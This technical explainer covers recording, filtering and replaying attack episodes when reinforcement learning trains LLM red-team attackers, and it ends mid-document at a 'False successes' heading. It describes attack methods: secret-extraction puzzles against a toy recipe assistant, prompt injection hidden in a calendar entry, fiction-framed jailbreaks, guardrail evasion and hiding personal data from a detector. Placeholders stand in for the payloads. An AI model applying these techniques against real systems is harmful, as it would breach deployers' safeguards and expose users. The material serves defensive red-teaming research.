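# Storing and replaying attack trajectories in reinforcement learning for red-teaming

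## How red-teaming by reinforcement learning works and why attacks are stored

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developers can correct the faults before others exploit them. Early red-teamers wrote these inputs by hand. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes them, and developers often train that model by reinforcement learning. Each output the model produces receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 trained one language model to attack another and took the score from a toxicity classifier.

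A training run of this kind produces a lot of data. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reports three runs that generated 36,864 attacks each. Each attack needed a reply from the target model and a verdict on that reply. Many training algorithms use such data for one update and then discard it, but developers can store it to train the attacker again and for other purposes. The data they choose to store and later retrieve affects what the models learn.

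### Attacker, target and judge

The *attacker* is the model being trained to write attacks. The *target* is the model or application under attack, which some papers call the victim or the defender. The *judge* scores whether an attack worked, and may be a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model. One complete interaction between them is an *episode*, or *trajectory*.

In a harmless example, a recipe assistant's instructions contain the code word MARIGOLD and an order to keep it secret. The attacker tries to obtain the word by sending a message, labelled ATTACK-1 here, that presents the request as a word puzzle. The assistant replies with the word. The judge, a rule that searches the reply for MARIGOLD, returns a score of 1, and the episode ends. A refusal would have scored 0. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attackers of this type, records an episode in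 the same way, as the attacker's initial prompt, the attack, the target's response and the judge's report.

A single score gives little information about how to change the attacker. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind many recent attackers, therefore compares several attacks on the same goal. In Tava's runs the attacker wrote 16 attacks per goal, and each received an *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 get the same score, for example because they all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The share of groups with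 uniform scores fell from about 61% in the first three updates of Tava's runs to about 11% in the last three.

The usual measure of an attacker's strength is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful against a named target. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal. Tava's trained attackers succeeded on the first attempt for 58% to 81% of the 26 goals set aside to check progress during training, and within eight attempts for all 26.

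In a multi-turn episode, the attacker reads the goal and the conversation so far before writing each message. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole dialogue as one training example and gives it a single score, which is 1 if the judge's estimate of harm exceeds 0.5 at any turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues score every turn, make each one a separate training example, and stop the conversation once a reply scores above 0.9. In both systems, the record is closely tied to the target that produced it, because the attacker's third message responds to a second reply that a newer version of the target might never give.

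An attacker may target a tool-using agent, a model that reads files or web pages and acts for a user, without ever conversing with it. *PIPETTE* (2026) uses prompt injection, in which the attack is a string placed in material the agent reads while working on someone else's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to list tomorrow's meetings, and one calendar entry contains a string, represented here by the placeholder INJECTION-1, meant to make the agent create an empty file. The judge checks whether the file exists. To replay this episode, a developer needs the string, the user's request, the altered calendar and the agent's actions, because the same string may fail in another document.

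### Why the attacker narrows

Most attackers share one training objective. In the form that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give it, with *J* for the judge's score, it is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta,\; y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

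Here *x* is an attack from the attacker $p_\theta$, *y* is the reply of the target $p_\phi$, and the expectation is the average score over many attacks and replies. The second term penalizes the attacker for diverging from a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the attacker as it was before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the attacker's attacks, of the logarithm of the ratio of each attack's probability under the attacker to its probability under the reference model. The penalty keeps the attacks close to natural language, and λ sets its weight.

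The first term does not reward variety. An average score can never exceed the best single score, so the attacker can maximize the term by writing only its best attack. The penalty counteracts this to a degree that depends on λ. At the exact optimum, an attack's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{\bar J(x)/\lambda}$, where $\bar J(x)$ is its average score. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two attacks with average scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the better one is 2.7 times as probable as the other at λ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as probable at λ = 0.01.

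The formula would still give equal probability to two attacks that are equally good and equally natural. But training approaches that result by sampling attacks, which creates a feedback loop. An attack that is sampled early and succeeds becomes more probable, so it appears more often in the next batch and gains again, while an attack that is never sampled earns no score. Zheng and colleagues give the same intuition, that once the attacker has found a few rewarding patterns, it repeats them and stops exploring. This narrowing to a few similar attacks is called *mode collapse*.

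Increasing the KL penalty is a poor way to keep attacks varied. *PISmith* (2026) splits the KL divergence into the attacker's negative entropy and its cross-entropy with the reference model. Reducing the first term makes the attacks more varied, but reducing the second pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model with no knowledge of attacking. *PISmith* therefore drops the cross-entropy term and rewards entropy alone. Entropy worked less well for Bullwinkel and colleagues. An adaptive bonus helped slightly but was hard to tune, and another method stabilised the variety of individual words without changing the dominant strategy.

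An attacker can collapse even onto attacks that do not work. In an early experiment, reported in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to write prompts that would draw false statements from GPT-3. Their reward combined a classifier's score with a diversity term, which measured how much the prompts in a batch differed. Without the diversity term, the attacker wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. In a similar test that sought toxic text from GPT-2-xl, the attacker trained without the term wrote little except the words "would" and "you", and none of its prompts drew a toxic reply. With the term, 31% of replies were toxic, though some collapse remained.

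The problem also occurs with newer models. Tava measured it by *mean pairwise embedding distance*, the average distance between all pairs of attacks after an encoder turns each attack into a vector. Over 24 updates, this distance among attacks on the same goal fell from between 0.22 and 0.24 to about 0.14, although some of the fall may reflect the attacks' growing length. First-attempt success meanwhile rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 81%. In two of the three runs, the attacks became more varied, by as much as 66%, before they narrowed. Tava also used automated labels to sort the successful attacks by method, and found that the share that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% early in training to 63% late. All three runs trained the target alongside the attacker, so they cannot show how much of the narrowing comes from training the two together.

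Narrow attacks are a problem for anyone repairing the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target alongside the larger of two single-turn attackers, which cut the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 18.8% to 4.7%. After this training, the rate was still 24% on a collection of jailbreaks in a different style. They suggest the narrow range of training attacks may be the reason.

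### Learning from past episodes

A *policy* is the rule a model uses to pick its outputs. An attacker's policy consists of its weights and sampling settings. *On-policy* learning uses only episodes that the current attacker has just produced. *Off-policy* learning uses episodes from some other policy, such as the attacker as it was 50 updates ago. The policy that produced a stored episode is called that episode's *behaviour policy*. GRPO and the older, related method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are on-policy because each round starts with fresh attacks.

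The idea of keeping old episodes is much older than language models. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) already used the term *experience replay*, though most authors cite the later journal article, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992). Lin's simulated agents had to find food and avoid enemies. The learning methods of the time used each experience for one adjustment and then discarded it, which Lin thought wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others involve harm, such as damage to the agent. His agents stored their experiences and learned from them again.

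Lin's 1992 article also describes when replay fails. If the laws of the environment change quickly, old experience becomes irrelevant or harmful. Replaying one experience too often does harm too. For example, an action that brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time will look safe to an agent that keeps replaying the one occasion when nothing happened. Finally, old actions can misrepresent the current policy, so an agent that has learned to choose well in some situation will underrate that situation if it replays its earlier bad choices. For the more sensitive of his two learning methods, Lin got roughly the best results by skipping any stored action that the current policy would choose with a probability below 0.2.

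Replay became widely known through *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven video games from the screen image. They stored the million most recent frames and drew small batches from them at random. This let each experience contribute to many updates. It also broke the correlation between successive samples, which makes learning inefficient because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Their third reason for using replay was that a network's current behaviour determines its next training samples. If the best move at present is to go left, those samples come mostly from the left side of the screen, and the network can get stuck there. Averaging over past behaviour reduces this effect. Replay requires an off-policy learning method, so they chose Q-learning.

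Replay reduces the need to collect new experience, which also helps in red-teaming, especially early on, when few attacks succeed and most groups of attacks carry no signal. The concern about feedback loops applies too, because such a loop is how mode collapse happens. The argument about correlation applies differently. Single-turn attacks do not follow from one another as frames do, and those in a batch are alike mainly because the attacker has narrowed its range. A buffer that holds only the recent output of a collapsed attacker will not remove that similarity. Lin's condition that the environment's laws be stable is the hardest to meet, because the environment here is the target and the judge, and developers red-team a target in order to change it.

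### Three uses of a store

Replay is one use of stored attacks. For each item in a training batch, Lee and colleagues choose at random between a new attack and an old one from a replay buffer. They can train on old attacks because their training objective, trajectory balance, works with off-policy data.

A red-teaming system can also use stored attacks to judge how novel a new one is. Zheng and colleagues keep every episode of a run for this comparison, and one kind of bonus in the benchmark is larger the less a new attack resembles the stored ones. Their PPO attackers do not train on the old episodes.

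Finally, developers can collect stored attacks into an attack set and use it to train or test the target. In each round of Tava's loop, up to 64 successful attacks become training pairs that teach the target to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. Lee and colleagues tuned a target to refuse the attacks their method had found, and report that the tuned target also resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement-learning methods.

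Each use of stored attacks needs a different distribution of attacks. When developers filter, deduplicate or sample a store, most of the biases they introduce come from selecting attacks in a way that suits one use but distorts another.

Replay needs failures as well as successes, because the attacker learns from the contrast between them. Suppose the store for the recipe assistant holds 1,000 episodes. The attacker used word puzzles in 490 of them and succeeded in 90. It asked for a translation in 20 and succeeded in 10. In the other 490, it tried something else and failed. In the full store, translation is the better method, with a success rate of 50% against 18% for puzzles. If the store kept only the 100 successes, puzzles would seem better by nine to one.

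The novelty memory needs to contain every attack the attacker has tried. If it contains only the successes, the 490 failed attempts at other methods count as new, and the attacker can earn a bonus for repeating them.

In the attack set, variety matters more than how often each kind of attack occurred. If the target trains on all 100 successes, nine in ten examples will be puzzles, and it may remain vulnerable to translation attacks. The developer can correct this by sampling equally from both families of attack. Putting that balanced set in the replay buffer would distort the attacker's training, because no version of the attacker ever produced attacks in those proportions.

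After the target has learned to refuse puzzles, the 90 successful ones are still useful for testing whether the fault has come back, and they remain an accurate record of what the attacker has tried, but their stored score of 1 in the replay buffer is now wrong.

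## Recording episodes: contents, provenance and versions

After the recipe assistant learns to refuse word puzzles, its old episodes stay the same, even though some of their scores no longer hold. To find those scores, a developer needs to know which version of the assistant gave each reply and which judge scored it. Such details make up an episode's *provenance*, the record of its origin and history. They are easy to save during a run, but many can't be recovered afterwards.

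Ramos, Girgin and colleagues (2021), in *RLDS*, a description of Google's format and tools for reinforcement-learning datasets, recommend storing raw data without loss. The recorder keeps everything the interaction produces, in its original order, and makes no assumptions about later use. For red-teaming, a record that follows this advice has roughly these fields:

| Field | Contents | What it makes possible later |
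|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and goal | Episode number, group number, text of the goal | Comparing attacks on one goal; separating training from test data |
| Messages and tool history | Every message, tool call and tool result, with any document the attacker altered | Running the attack again |
| Target replies | Full text of each reply, including repeated samples | Applying a new judge without querying the target |
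| Attacker | Checkpoint, prompt, temperature and other sampling settings | Identifying the behaviour policy; measuring staleness |
| Token log-probabilities | Logarithm of the probability with which the attacker chose each token | Correcting for differences between the old and the current attacker |
| Target | Model version, system prompt, tools, filters, sampling settings | Finding outdated rewards |
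| Judge | Version, instructions, threshold | Finding scores that a better judge might change |
| Raw scores | Each component before weighting or rounding | Changing the weights or the threshold |
| Parent | The earlier attack from which a program or model made this one, and the method | Keeping related attacks together |
| Time | Start and end | Dating unannounced changes to a hosted target |
| Failure flags | Time-outs, blocked requests, shortened text, reason for ending | Separating refusals from broken runs |

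The sampling settings matter because they change the probability of each attack. A temperature above 1 flattens the attacker's probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Lee and colleagues generate each new attack at a temperature of either 1 or a random value between 0.5 and 2, so two attacks from the same checkpoint can come from quite different distributions. Suppose the attacker chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.75 and 0.25. If the attacker picks the likelier token 20 times in a row at a temperature of 2, but the record gives the probabilities for a temperature of 1, the attack will appear $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, times as probable as it was.

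An error of that size would ruin any algorithm that compares old and new probabilities. Tava's training loss, for instance, uses the ratio between each token's probability under the current attacker and its probability under the attacker at the start of the job. Trajectory balance needs no such ratio, and the replay buffer of Lee and colleagues has no field for it. A developer who keeps every checkpoint can calculate missing log-probabilities later, but has to run the old model over each attack again.

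Failure flags keep infrastructure errors from being counted as failed attacks. DefectDojo, a system for tracking security faults, accepts results from PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, and separates refusals from infrastructure errors such as rate limits and time-outs. An attack interrupted by an infrastructure error never finished, so its result is not evidence about the target. Counting it as a failure can mislead the attacker. Suppose long and short attacks both succeed half the time when they finish, but a fifth of the long ones time out. The recorded success rates are then 40% for long attacks and 50% for short ones, and the attacker will learn to write shorter attacks even though they work no better against the target.

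It also helps to record why an episode ended. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026), which presents an open-source library for reinforcement-learning datasets, distinguishes natural endings from cut-offs at a time limit, because an algorithm that confuses them misestimates future rewards. An attack in a red-teaming conversation that reaches its turn limit might have succeeded one message later. Tava's judge has room for only 2,048 tokens, so it sometimes receives only part of a reply. Tava logs how often this happens in each job, and flagging the affected episodes would also let someone find and check those replies.

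Full histories take up a lot of space because each input to the target contains the whole conversation so far. If the recorder saves every input in full, a conversation of *N* turns produces $N^2$ stored messages, so 50 turns produce 2,500, of which only 99 are distinct. *Log Files*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation tool Inspect, reports that storing repeated messages once and compressing the files better made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller. This method loses no information, unlike the common shortcut of keeping only the final attack.

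### Separate scores and attacker steps

Lee and colleagues reward an attack for the harm in the target's replies and for reading like natural text. With *h* for the average logarithm of the judge's harm score over several replies, and ℓ for the attack's log-probability under the reference model, the logarithm of their reward is

$$\log R(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\beta} + \frac{\ell(x)}{\gamma}$$

where β and γ set the weights. Their replay buffer holds the attack, *h* and ℓ, and the trainer calculates the reward when it needs it. Suppose ATTACK-1 has *h* = −0.1 and ℓ = −60, and ATTACK-2 has *h* = −0.5 and ℓ = −40. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the log rewards are −61 and −45, so training favours ATTACK-2. With β = 0.01 they are −70 and −90, and training favours ATTACK-1. Nobody could get from the first pair to the second if the store contained only the totals. Lee and colleagues had good reason to want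 this freedom, since they tried eleven values of β and found that the balance between harm and variety depended heavily on it. Separate scores also let them keep ℓ when they changed targets and recalculate only *h*.

Their buffer, however, contains no target replies, so anyone who changes the judge must query the target again. The average also hides differences between replies. An attack whose two replies score 0.9 and 0.1 has the same *h* as one whose replies both score 0.3, although only the first drew a clearly harmful reply.

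*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (TBA; Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) records which version of the attacker produced each episode. One process trains the attacker, while others use a slightly outdated copy of it to write attacks, which they then score. From time to time, the system pauses to move new episodes to a shared buffer and give the writing processes the latest weights. Each stored episode contains the attacker's prompt, the attack, the reward and the training step at which the process that wrote it last received new weights. If that step is 460 and the trainer has reached step 500, the episode's staleness is 40 updates. TBA uses this number to favour recent episodes in part of its sampling.

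Staleness in steps takes little space to store but is only a rough guide to how much the attacker has changed, because forty small updates may change it less than one large update does. Token log-probabilities measure the change directly for a given attack. TBA also keeps only the newest copy when its writers produce the same text twice. That is reasonable in a working buffer, but if no other log exists, the developer loses the record of when the attack first appeared and how many times it occurred.

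### RLDS and Reverb

RLDS, unlike the storage tool Reverb, is a format for permanent reinforcement learning datasets. Each dataset is a collection of episodes made up of steps. A step has an observation, an action, a reward and a discount, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Flags mark the first and last steps and show whether the episode ended naturally or was cut off. A single-turn attack can be stored as two steps. In the first, the observation is the goal, the action is the attack and the reward is the score. The second has only an observation, the target's reply.

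RLDS can store everything else in the table above as metadata, but requires none of it. Ramos and colleagues give the weights of the policy behind an episode as an example of such metadata. The project's documentation, of which Ecosyste.ms hosts a copy, proposes fields for the episode's identifier, the agent, the environment's configuration and the experiment, and a flag for invalid episodes, such as those that a machine failure interrupted. According to the documentation, RLDS ignores metadata about a whole recording session when it loads a dataset, so a judge's version recorded only there, and not in each episode, will be missing from the loaded dataset.

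Younis and colleagues point out that RLDS has no built-in way to rebuild the environment that generated the data. Their own library stores the environment's specification, its random seeds, any wrappers that alter its behaviour and the versions of the software it needs. Similar information may be enough to rebuild a target model if the developer holds its weights. A hosted model's specification may be little more than a name, and the provider can change the model behind that name.

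Reverb (Cassirer, Barth-Maron and colleagues, 2021) serves as the replay buffer itself. Each item consists of a key, a priority, references to the underlying data and a count of how often the trainer has sampled it. The data can include anything the developer turns into numerical arrays, such as log-probabilities. But Reverb removes an item when the buffer is full or the item reaches its sampling limit, and it frees the memory once no other item refers to the same data. The item's sampling count is also lost unless an earlier checkpoint included the item.

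Reverb also selects items without access to their contents. It can take the oldest, newest or highest-priority item, or choose at random. To sample equally from two attack families, a developer needs a separate table for each or another program that sets the priorities. For these reasons, Reverb cannot be the only store. It is safer to write each episode to a permanent log first and then add it to Reverb with its identifier, so that developers can trace every training batch to full records.

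### Logs, views and snapshots

The permanent log should be *append-only*, meaning that programs can add entries but not change or remove them. Inspect partly follows this practice. According to UK AISI's *eval logs*, it writes a log even when a run fails, and a retry leaves the earlier log in place. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that a new scoring run creates a new file by default and adds its scores beside the old ones. Users can choose to overwrite the old scores, but in an attack store this would destroy the evidence of which rewards the attacker had trained on. The open-source scanner garak files scores under the name of the detector that gave them, so it can also store scores from more than one judge.

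The replay buffer and the attack set then become *views* of the log. A view is a list of episode identifiers selected by a program, stored with the program's version and settings. If a filter rejects the wrong episodes, the developer can correct the program and rebuild the view. If the filter had deleted those episodes, the developer could neither recover them nor measure the bias introduced by removing them.

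Linking each prompt to the one it came from helps to reconstruct how an attack came about. In Microsoft's PyRIT, a converter can transform a prompt before it is sent, and the record contains the text before and after conversion, a hash of each version, and the identifiers of the converter and the original prompt. The record format can also change. An earlier version of Microsoft's *memory data types*, which documents PyRIT's records, listed the scorer's identifier next to the error status, but a later version no longer lists it there. Each record therefore needs a version number for its format.

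A *snapshot* preserves the log and its views at one moment. Its *manifest* lists each file with its number of records and a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash. The manifest should also identify the code, the record format and the previous snapshot. Tava keeps hashes of the configuration, datasets and code, along with package versions, model identifiers, the container image (a packaged copy of the software environment) and numerical results. A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed, so the check cannot detect a score that was wrong when it was recorded.

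### Why a seed is not enough

A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices. If the data are fixed and the software is deterministic, the seed is enough to repeat a training run. Younis and colleagues note that stored seeds also regenerate episodes, as long as the same policy acts and its randomness is also seeded. But an attacker with a replay buffer creates its own data as it trains. Suppose a rounding difference on a graphics processor changes one token of an attack at step 10. The target may reply differently and the judge may give another score, so a different episode enters the buffer. If the trainer samples that episode at step 30, the attacker's weights change, and so may every attack it writes from then on. Two runs with the same seed might then both draw item 417 from the buffer but get unrelated attacks. In a system like TBA, the buffer's contents also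 depend on which process finishes first.

Tava notes that a model's sampling can vary when it processes the same input again, and tries to prevent this by fixing the versions of the code and configuration. Its runs also save their training state in atomic checkpoints, which save either completely or not at all. To repeat a run with replay, a developer needs the contents of the buffer, the attacker's weights, the state of the optimiser and of the random-number generator, and a list of the episodes in each batch. The list is the most useful for finding faults, because it lets the developer repeat the updates without generating any attacks. In Reverb, the training program can trigger a checkpoint when it saves the network's weights, so that the two match. The server blocks new reads and writes during the checkpoint, which can take several minutes.

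Keeping data is more reliable than regenerating it. When Younis and colleagues rebuilt D4RL, a standard collection of robot and maze datasets, they followed the original procedures on current software, but the new data differed from the old because the simulators had changed. A hosted language model can change more than a simulator, and without notice.

### One record under two judges

Suppose the recipe assistant's first judge, J-1, searches each reply for the exact string MARIGOLD. One attack is a request for the code word letter by letter, and the assistant spells it out with hyphens between the letters. J-1 finds no match and returns 0. A developer later notices the mistake and writes J-2, which removes spaces and punctuation before searching.

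| Field | Original record | After the change of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and goal | Episode 412, group 26; obtain the code word | Unchanged |
| Messages and tool history | ATTACK-2, one message; no tools | Unchanged |
| Target reply | REPLY-2, the letters with hyphens between them | Unchanged |
| Attacker | Step 120, prompt A-1, temperature 1 | Unchanged |
| Token log-probabilities | 18 values, sum −31.4 | Unchanged |
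| Target | Assistant 1.3, system prompt P-4, no filter, temperature 0 | Unchanged |
| Judge and raw score | J-1: 0 | J-1: 0; J-2: 1 |
| Log-probability under reference model | −40.2 | Unchanged |
| Parent | None | Unchanged |
| Time | 14 September, 10:32 | Episode unchanged; J-2's score dated 2 October |
| Failure flags | None; ended after its single turn | Unchanged |

The right-hand column is a view of the log. The log keeps the original record unchanged and stores J-2's score as a new entry that refers to episode 412. The developer has not queried the target again or recalculated the log-probabilities. Only a new query can show whether a newer version of the assistant would give the same reply.

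The change also affects episodes whose own scores stay the same. Suppose group 26 contains 16 attacks, of which J-1 counted 4 as successes, and J-2 changes only this one verdict, raising the number of successes to 5. The advantage of ATTACK-2 rises from about −0.58 to +1.48, and that of each earlier success falls from 1.73 to 1.48. Advantages are therefore not suitable to store as permanent facts, but the trainer can calculate them from the group's scores if the log still has the whole group. If the store had kept only successes, it would have discarded episode 412 before anyone found the error in J-1.

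### Splitting by goal and family

Developers should split attacks into training and test sets before mutating or replaying any of them. Suppose a program rewrites one attack nine times, and a developer assigns each of the ten versions at random, with an 80% chance of going into training. For any version in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. A target that has learned to refuse the training versions will probably refuse the test version too. The attack success rate on the test set will then be misleadingly low, while attacks from an independent source still succeed.

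Splitting attacks into training and test sets late is a bigger problem when attacks are replayed. By then the attacker may have trained on the test attacks many times, and its newer attacks may derive from them, so removing the originals does not undo their influence.

Tava splits the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, into 286 for training, 26 for checking progress and 208 for testing. A second test set holds 172 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, leaving out those about chemical and biological harm. Tava hashes and stores all the sets before training begins, and blocks the run if a count or hash doesn't match. This stops a request from moving between sets unnoticed when someone edits a file or reruns the preparation script.

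Tava, however, divides the data by request, not by attack family. A program assigns the family labels later by comparing each successful attack with seven short descriptions of methods. An attacker that learns to present training requests as fiction can do the same with test requests. Such a split can therefore show whether an attack method works on new requests, but not whether a repaired target resists a new method. Tava's runs ended before anyone scored the test sets, so they provide no results on either point.

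A split by both goal and attack family can separate the target's resistance to new requests from its resistance to new methods. The attacker and target train only on the training goals and families. Evaluation then uses known families with new goals to measure the first, new families with known goals to measure the second, and new families with new goals as the hardest test.

Families are harder to hold out than goals because the attacker invents methods as it trains. One workable rule is to write the family descriptions before the run, compare each new attack with them as it is logged, and exclude any match with a held-out family from training. The parent field can be used to find and exclude the match's descendants too. Labelling errors will still let some attacks through. Tava's program gives each attack one label even if it combines several methods, so a translation request inside a story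 could be labelled only as fiction. If translation is the held-out family, a safer rule is to exclude every attack that uses translation at all.

### Access, deletion and release

Tava keeps the raw benchmark text, attacks, answers, training examples and adapters private. The adapters are small sets of weights learned in training, and anyone with the attacker's adapter and its public base model could generate new attacks. The analyses use numerical summaries. The study excludes production systems, working malicious payloads and outside model services. Its computing jobs can connect only to addresses on an approved list, which includes dataset hosts only during preparation, and a switch stops the scripts at their next checkpoint. In a larger organisation, access can also vary by task. Someone who maintains the judge needs the replies, but most people who follow the results need only counts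 and rates.

Attack stores can contain personal data even if nobody intended to collect any. A prompt-injection episode may include a real calendar or inbox, and a target may reveal a real person's details in its reply. Using invented documents avoids much of the risk from calendars and inboxes. Recorders can also replace names, addresses and account numbers with consistent placeholders, such as PERSON-1, before writing to the log. This conflicts with the advice to store everything without loss, but the loss is usually worth accepting because the placeholders preserve the structure of the attack.

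Deletion conflicts with an append-only log. If a person asks for their data to be erased, the developer has to remove it from the log, every view and snapshot, the replay buffer and the backups. One solution is to encrypt each episode with its own key. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable but leaves the files and their hashes intact. The developer has to delete any unencrypted copies in the buffer separately. A short log entry can then record the date of the deletion and the reason for it. Hashes of the original text may have to be deleted too, because someone could recover a telephone number by hashing every possible number until one matches. Deletion does not remove what a model has already learned from the episode, but the list of episodes in each batch shows which checkpoints the episode influenced.

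One reason to release stored attacks is that, as Ramos et al. and Younis et al. both argue, interaction data are expensive to collect and useful beyond the project that produced them. Other researchers could also use the episodes to check whether the judge was right, test new filters and look for attack families that the original developers missed.

The main argument against release is that attacks work on models other than the one they were made for. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model, and found that on average 65% of its attacks also drew harmful responses from GPT-4o, a commercial model. They warn that others could use their method to attack commercial systems on a large scale, and suggest filtering harmful responses with the classifier used to train the attacker. Fixing the original target is therefore not enough to make old attacks safe to publish.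 Publishing them can also spoil them as a test, since other developers may train on them.

Tava did not collect human labels of attack methods or have people audit the judge's verdicts, and nobody outside the project can do so without the raw text. A developer could publish the code, record format, manifests and summaries, and give vetted researchers access to a sample of the attacks and replies. This is weaker than full publication because outsiders must trust the choice of researchers and of the sample, but it is better for attacks that still work on deployed models. If the sample were drawn at random from the whole log, including failures, the researchers could estimate how often the judge was wrong in either direction.

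## Filtering: which episodes enter the store

The log keeps every episode, but a replay buffer or an attack set needs only some of them. A filter is a rule that selects those episodes, and every filter rejects some that it should have kept. Lee and colleagues add every new attack to their replay buffer, but add only attacks that score well for both harm and fluency to a second collection, on which they later train a fresh attacker.

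*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of filters at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The attacker tries to get past the guardrails of a financial-services system, which check the text entering and leaving its language model. In each of 50 rounds, it writes 12 attacks for each of 4 goals. A judge gives each response a compliance score *c* from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the system kept to its policy. The attacker's reward is 1 − *c*, and a *c* below 0.25 counts as a break. In early tests, manual checks showed that the rewards could overstate the number of real breaks.

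### Failed measurements

If the target returns nothing, or a program cannot read the judge's output, Liu and colleagues give the episode a placeholder score of *c* = 1 (full compliance), so that the attacker isn't rewarded for a service outage. They count these episodes separately and exclude them from the update, because the score would otherwise teach the attacker that the attack had failed when its outcome is unknown.

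In their system, refusals, requests that an input filter blocked, and attacks that left out something the task required also score 1. These are real results that the attacker should learn from, so the store's filter has to use the failure flag, not the score.

This filter makes mistakes when the attack itself caused the failure. An attack may make the target write until it times out, or draw a reply so harmful that the judge, a language model, refuses to grade it. The filter then discards some of the most serious successes. To avoid such refusals, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran five of the six judges it compared on a model without the usual refusals from safety training. Developers can look for the problem by comparing failure rates across attack families, since ordinary network faults should affect all families about equally.

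### Invalid and off-goal attacks

Guo and colleagues apply two filters during a dialogue. A format filter drops any output missing the attacker's reasoning or its message to the target. A topic filter uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the probability that the message contradicts the goal exceeds 0.1, the filter ends that branch of the dialogue.

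Attackers trained with both filters had an average success rate of 76.2% against three targets, compared with 65.5% without the format filter, 69.3% without the topic filter and 51.2% without either. But during reinforcement learning, the share of malformed outputs grew from almost none to over 70%, and the attacker received no penalty for them because the format filter removed them before each update. Guo and colleagues had to change the training loss to stop the increase. The filter's rejection rate is therefore worth logging, since a rise can signal a problem with the attacker.

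The topic filter can remove indirect attacks. An attacker that wants the recipe assistant's code word might begin by telling the assistant to keep it secret, then ask which flowers go well in a salad. The classifier may treat the opening as contradicting the goal and end a dialogue that would have succeeded two messages later.

Liu and colleagues need a stricter check for one of their tasks, in which the attacker must hide a particular piece of personal data, such as a given telephone number, in a text so that a detector misses it. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, a simple reward would count this as a success, even though the detector is right to find nothing. The check therefore tests whether that exact value can still be recovered from the text.

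They compared several ways of checking whether a case contained the value, using 800 cases from the attacker. A program that converted the text to an image, transcribed it and searched the transcript missed the value in 19% of the cases that contained it and wrongly found it in 5% of those that did not. These error rates were 3.5% and 3% for Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, and 3% and 2.5% for Jev, a commercial model that makes decisions instead of writing text. All three made fewer errors overall on 1,200 cases adapted from a public benchmark.

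If the check wrongly finds the value, it admits attacks that avoided the task to the store. When it misses the value, it rejects valid attacks, probably the best-disguised ones, because an unusual spelling can fool the check as well as the detector. The attacker would then learn to use only disguises that the check can recognize.

### Fluency

Developers filter for fluency because a simple defence can catch unnatural text. Lee and colleagues admit an attack to their second collection only if its log-probability under the reference model is above −100. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so this filter also penalizes length. If each token has a log-probability of −4, an attack of 20 tokens scores −80 and passes, while an equally fluent one of 30 tokens scores −120 and fails.

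An unusual subject also lowers an attack's log-probability. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical attacks with nearly equal harm scores but log-probabilities of −83, −88 and −26. The filter would admit all three, but the first two could not get much longer before it rejected them. It may also reject attacks that mix languages, a method that Guo and colleagues' attacker discovered. If the real target has no fluency defence, the filter would be leaving out attacks that could work against it. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for length but not for subject or language.

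*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training varied attackers, uses a classifier that detects gibberish. It requires only that the attacks' average score reach a set level, and gives no extra reward for fluency beyond that. This produced slightly more varied attacks than rewarding fluency without limit, but the differences were mostly within the variation between runs.

### False successes

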